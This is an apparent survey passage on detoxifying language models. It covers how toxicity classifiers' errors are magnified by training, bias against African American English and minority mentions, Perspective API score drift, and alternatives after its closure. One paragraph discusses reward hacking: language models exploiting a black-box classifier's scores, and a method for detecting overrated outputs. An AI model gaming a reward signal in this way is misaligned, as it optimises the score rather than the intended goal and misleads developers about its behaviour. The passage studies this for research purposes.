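Developers publish little that would help a customer compare released models. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* lists the evaluations in the technical reports for eight models or model families, including Qwen3, OpenAI's o1, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5. Five of the eight cover safety and three cover stereotypes, but the paper lists no toxicity evaluation for any of them.

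The list is too harsh on at least one entry, which combines GPT-4 and GPT-5. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 did include RealToxicityPrompts results, with GPT-4 producing toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. The broader pattern is still plausible, since developers' safety tests often measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. A model can refuse every request for a hateful essay and still insult a rude user, so customers who care about that would have to test for it directly.

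## Errors in the toxicity score and harm to minority speech

Nearly all the toxicity figures so far come from automatic classifiers, and many of the methods also use a classifier to select training text or supply a reward. If the classifier gives high toxicity scores to some kind of harmless text, the method will make the model write less of it, and this loss will be measured as a reduction in toxicity.

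### How training magnifies a classifier's errors

Suppose a classifier gives a harmless sentence containing the word "gay" a toxicity score of 0.6, and a similar sentence without the word a score of 0.1. If the reward is one minus the score, the first sentence's reward is 0.5 lower. In the ideal solution to the objective behind PPO and DPO, this makes the first sentence $e^{0.5/\beta}$ times less likely relative to the second, where $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting from the original model. That factor is 2.7 with $\beta = 0.5$, 148 with $\beta = 0.1$ and about 22,000 with $\beta = 0.05$. When $\beta$ is low, a moderate scoring error can therefore almost stop the model from producing the sentence. Real training usually stops short of the ideal solution, which limits this effect.

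False positives also make up a larger share of the texts the classifier flags as toxic as real toxicity becomes rarer. Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts, 100 of them toxic, and the classifier flags 90% of the toxic texts and 5% of the harmless ones. It flags 135 texts, and two thirds of them are toxic. If detoxification leaves only five toxic texts in 1,000, the classifier flags about 54, and only about 8% of those are toxic. Any further training that lowers the score will then act mainly on harmless text.

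*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2022) traces such errors to annotators' mistakes and to patterns that happen to accompany a label in the training data. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to catch the problem during training. They train one model to find answers that a reward model overrates, and another to detect such answers from the reward model's internal representations. Researchers couldn't apply this method to Perspective API because they can't see its internals. A language model trained with policy gradient methods can still exploit a classifier behind an API, because these methods require only the value of the score.

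### Higher perplexity on African American English

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, looked for this kind of damage in GPT-2 medium. They tested PPLM, GeDi, further training on harmless text, and a filter that kept the least toxic of ten continuations. All four methods relied on Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments with human toxicity labels.

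The main test used tweets in African American English, a variety that many Black Americans speak, and rewrites of those tweets in mainstream English. Both versions of a tweet have the same meaning, so a difference in perplexity reflects the wording. Xu and colleagues also collected 1,000 non-toxic tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

Detoxification raised perplexity on all the harmless tweets, but considerably more on those in African American English or mentioning minorities. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on mainstream tweets and 4.3 on tweets mentioning minorities. Stronger detoxification widened the gap. Perplexity on African American English was about three times that on mainstream English for untreated GPT-2, and about 400 times with GeDi at high strength.

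Detoxification also damaged the text that the models generated. Crowdworkers compared continuations from each detoxified model with continuations from untreated GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each variety of English. The detoxified continuations were less toxic, but those from all four methods tended to change the subject after prompts in African American English. Crowdworkers preferred GeDi's text for staying on topic half as often after these prompts as after mainstream ones.

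Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to the labelled comments. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so the names of minority groups appear more often in toxic comments. A classifier trained on these comments learns to treat the dialect and the names as signs of toxicity. Training a language model on the comments labelled harmless gives it fewer examples of either.

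This explanation fits all four methods, but the evidence for it comes from earlier studies of toxicity labels. Retraining with corrected labels would have tested it more directly. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rise in perplexity comes from training on comments and testing on tweets. This mismatch may raise perplexity most for a dialect the model already predicted poorly, but it is a weaker explanation for the similar effect of mainstream words like "Muslim".

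### High scores that people disagree with

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) compared automatic scores with human ratings. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on versions of C4, a large web corpus. The strictest version kept only documents with a Perspective score of 0.05 or less, which left 22% of the corpus. They also filtered the models' output with a different classifier, generating up to four continuations and stopping when one scored low enough. The table gives the toxicity probability.

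| Method | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Output filter | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Both filters | 0.01 | 0.08 |

People then rated 300 continuations from each of several versions. A random sample from a detoxified model would contain few high-scoring texts, so Welbl and colleagues added more of them and corrected for this in the averages. Average human ratings fell roughly in step with the automatic scores, so the methods reduced toxicity. But after strong detoxification, raters considered most very high-scoring texts harmless. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

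When real toxicity becomes rare, false alarms should make up a larger share of flagged texts, as in the example of 1,000 texts, so this increase doesn't prove that a method has exploited the classifier. But it does make lowering the score further a poor reason to continue training. Welbl and colleagues doubt that doing so would reduce toxicity as people judge it.

Filtering also reduced the model's coverage of some groups more than others, meaning its ability to predict text by or about them. The untreated model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Training on filtered text raised the loss more for actresses. Among the ethnic groups tested, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase afterwards, so filtering probably did not just worsen an existing weakness. The loss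 also rose more for tweets in African American English than for mainstream tweets, which the untreated model already predicted better.

Automatic scores can misrepresent how toxic a model is towards different users. When prompted with tweets in African American English, the model trained on the most strictly filtered text had a toxicity probability of 0.22, compared with 0.14 for mainstream tweets. Human raters gave the two sets of continuations average toxicity ratings of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference smaller than the standard errors. With only 100 texts per condition, the raters could have missed a small gap, but the classifier probably caused at least part of the gap in the automatic scores.

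### Do the findings hold for newer models?

Both studies used small models without instruction tuning, and apparently no one has repeated their perplexity tests on detoxified versions of current models. More recent studies cover parts of the process.

Filters for training data still seem to remove African American English more often than mainstream English. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, tested 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality on web documents and found this difference in 13. However, they identified the dialect with a classifier, using documents it rated at least 80% likely to contain African American English. When native speakers checked such documents in C4, they found features of the dialect in fewer than a third. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names, so some of the filters may have been rejecting poor web pages rather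 than the dialect.

Results are more mixed for reward models, which supply the scores for preference training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 of them. After a program converted the texts into African American English, all 17 agreed less often with human preferences, by four percentage points on average, and all gave the converted texts lower scores. But on pairs written by people, 11 of the 17 gave African American English the higher average score, though two of those differences were not statistically significant. The unnatural wording of the converted texts may therefore explain part of the apparent bias. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) also found no uniform penalty. Reward models gave words found only in African American English higher scores than words found only in mainstream English, but whether they penalised whole reasoning texts in the dialect depended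 on the task and the model.

Yang's other experiment suggests that training could cause harm even with an unbiased classifier. In base versions of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, the gradients for the same problem in African American English and in mainstream English were less alike than those for two unrelated mainstream documents. Fine-tuning on harmless mainstream text may therefore do little to preserve the model's ability to predict African American English.

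Safety training may, however, reduce some differences in how models treat dialects. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared the official Llama 3.1 8B with an uncensored version on questions in African American English. The uncensored version adapted its style to the dialect more strongly, giving explanations that scored 11% higher for reading ease. The comparison measured style, not toxicity or coverage.

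Equal reductions in toxicity across groups don't rule out harm to minority speech. Klein and Nabi report that their method detoxified text about 13 groups evenly, but a model could achieve this by avoiding all 13 subjects. Some losses of dialect also matter less than others. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that reply in mainstream English, but those users still need a model that understands them when they write in their own dialect.

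### Checks that can reveal the damage

The easiest check is to score the text with a second classifier, but this helps only where the two classifiers make different errors. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) found that Perspective API's scores on tweets had a correlation of 0.85 with Detoxify's and 0.72 with those of OpenAI's moderation service. Detoxify was trained on data from competitions run by Jigsaw, which also developed Perspective API, so the two classifiers may agree partly because they make the same mistakes. Saglam and Kalogerias's check of TIDE with Detoxify could reveal overfitting to Perspective API's errors, but probably not a bias that both classifiers have against a dialect.

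Toxicity classifiers that agree with each other can still disagree with people. In *Why So Toxic?* (2022), Perspective API made the same decision as another classifier, ToxicBert, on 96.1% of texts. But by the majority vote of three of the paper's authors, only about half of the texts that Perspective API flagged were toxic (a precision of 0.53).

Human raters can correct such errors, especially if they include speakers of the dialects in question. They should also see some low-scoring texts, because checking only high-scoring ones would reveal false alarms but not missed abuse. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation services often missed hate speech against disabled, Asian and Latino people. Training against such a service could make the missed abuse more common, because making flagged text less probable makes other text more probable. However, human ratings aren't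 an exact standard, as agreement among Welbl and colleagues' raters was only moderate. Rating also exposes people to abusive text.

Measuring perplexity separately for each dialect can reveal a loss of coverage. The useful figure is the change relative to mainstream English, since untreated models already differ:

$$\frac{\text{perplexity on the dialect, after}\,/\,\text{before}}{\text{perplexity on mainstream English, after}\,/\,\text{before}}$$

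A value of 1 means that detoxification affected both equally. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the same calculation for PPLM on tweets mentioning minorities gives 4.3/2.1, or about 2. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) splits paired texts into openings and continuations and measures perplexity for all four combinations of mainstream and African American English. This can also show whether a model expects mainstream English after an opening in African American English.

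A value near 1 doesn't rule out harm, particularly with an output filter. Suppose the filter accepts a text $x$ with probability $a(x)$, which is never below $\varepsilon$. The probability of the text after filtering is $p(x)\,a(x)/Z$, where $Z$ is the overall acceptance rate and can't exceed 1. Filtering therefore leaves every text with at least $\varepsilon$ times its original probability. For a text of $n$ tokens, the loss per token rises by at most

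$$-\frac{\ln\varepsilon}{n}$$

With 100 tokens and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit is 0.046, so perplexity rises by less than 5%. A filter that rejected 99% of texts about women would barely change the model's perplexity on such texts, even though readers would hardly ever see them. Welbl and colleagues, who derived this limit, therefore treat a large gap as evidence of bias but don't take a small gap as evidence of fairness. To test an output filter, a developer should also count how often it rejects harmless text about each group.

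### Perspective API's changing scores

Even a classifier with acceptable errors measures toxicity poorly if those errors change without notice. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 with a newer version of the classifier. The number of sentences in the most toxic quarter of the scale fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

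The changes also affected published rankings. HELM, a public benchmark then only about six months old, had scored 37 language models, each when it joined. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text, the share of output scored as toxic changed for 13 models, which moved 24 models to a different rank. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, rose from 35th to 23rd place.

The scores of detoxification methods were affected as well. The expected maximum toxicity of one method, UDDIA, fell from 0.332 to 0.236 within months of publication. This drop is more than four times the difference between Quark and PPO on web prompts.

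Rescoring only the output leaves the prompts divided into toxic and non-toxic by their 2020 scores, which makes models look less toxic than they do when prompts and output are scored at the same time. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' output with the date of scoring, and always rescore earlier methods' output before comparing methods.

Researchers have much the same access to Perspective API as customers have to a closed language model. They send text and receive numbers, but can't inspect the training labels, choose an older version or compute a gradient, so a method like PPLM needs its own classifier. Hartmann and colleagues also report that the service scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that is undocumented. This doesn't matter for 20-token continuations, but the score of a long training document may reflect only its opening.

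They also object to using the same classifier throughout a model's development. Among the papers they reviewed, 29 used Perspective API to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models. If the classifier wrongly removes text in a dialect from the training data, it will also tend to give the resulting model a better score for not writing in that dialect.

### After the closure

The Perspective API will close on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring old output alongside new output, but nobody will be able to do this with Perspective from January 2027, and TIDE will need another scorer.

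To preserve part of the record, Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts. They collected the scores between May and August 2026 and recorded the time of each request, because the service doesn't report a version number. The archive can't score new text, but researchers can run another classifier on the same texts and compare its scores with the archived ones. Converting between the two scales would be less reliable for detoxified output, where false alarms make up more of the high scores.

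No existing alternative to Perspective API meets all the requirements that Hartmann and colleagues propose for a replacement. Detoxify is open but covers seven languages, compared with Perspective API's 18, and uses Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the underlying model without changing its name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two open-weight language models for moderation, take a written policy as part of their input. This makes the definition of toxicity visible, but researchers who use different policies will measure different things.

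Using language models as moderators doesn't solve the problem with minority speech. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight of them on 300 posts containing slurs that members of the targeted groups also use among themselves, often with pride or affection. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. The models' agreement with these labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and was lowest for the slur against Black people. One model, WildGuard, flagged every friendly use, partly because the test used posts and its developers designed it mainly for conversations with chatbots.

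Rewriting the policy helped only to a limited extent. When Chance and Chang changed ShieldGemma's policy to allow reclaimed slurs, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy) for friendly uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the model also became more lenient towards hostile uses, so the change mostly made it more permissive rather than better at telling the two apart.

Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model has no group identity and therefore shouldn't use reclaimed slurs. On that view, a classifier that flags every slur may be acceptable for checking a chatbot's own replies, but it would be unsuitable for filtering training data or users' messages, because the model has to interpret these words correctly when people use them.

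Hartmann and colleagues want a replacement that is independent of any company, has numbered versions, reports how much annotators disagree, and accounts for who is speaking and to whom. Communities affected by abuse would help define what it measures. But information about speakers and their targets is sensitive, and nobody has yet found lasting funding for such a service. For now, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, and otherwise open-weight classifiers with a fixed version.

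Researchers can compute the gradients of an open-weight classifier, which makes its errors easier to study but also easier to exploit. A developer who uses such a classifier to train a language model should therefore test the model's outputs with human raters and a second classifier trained on different data.
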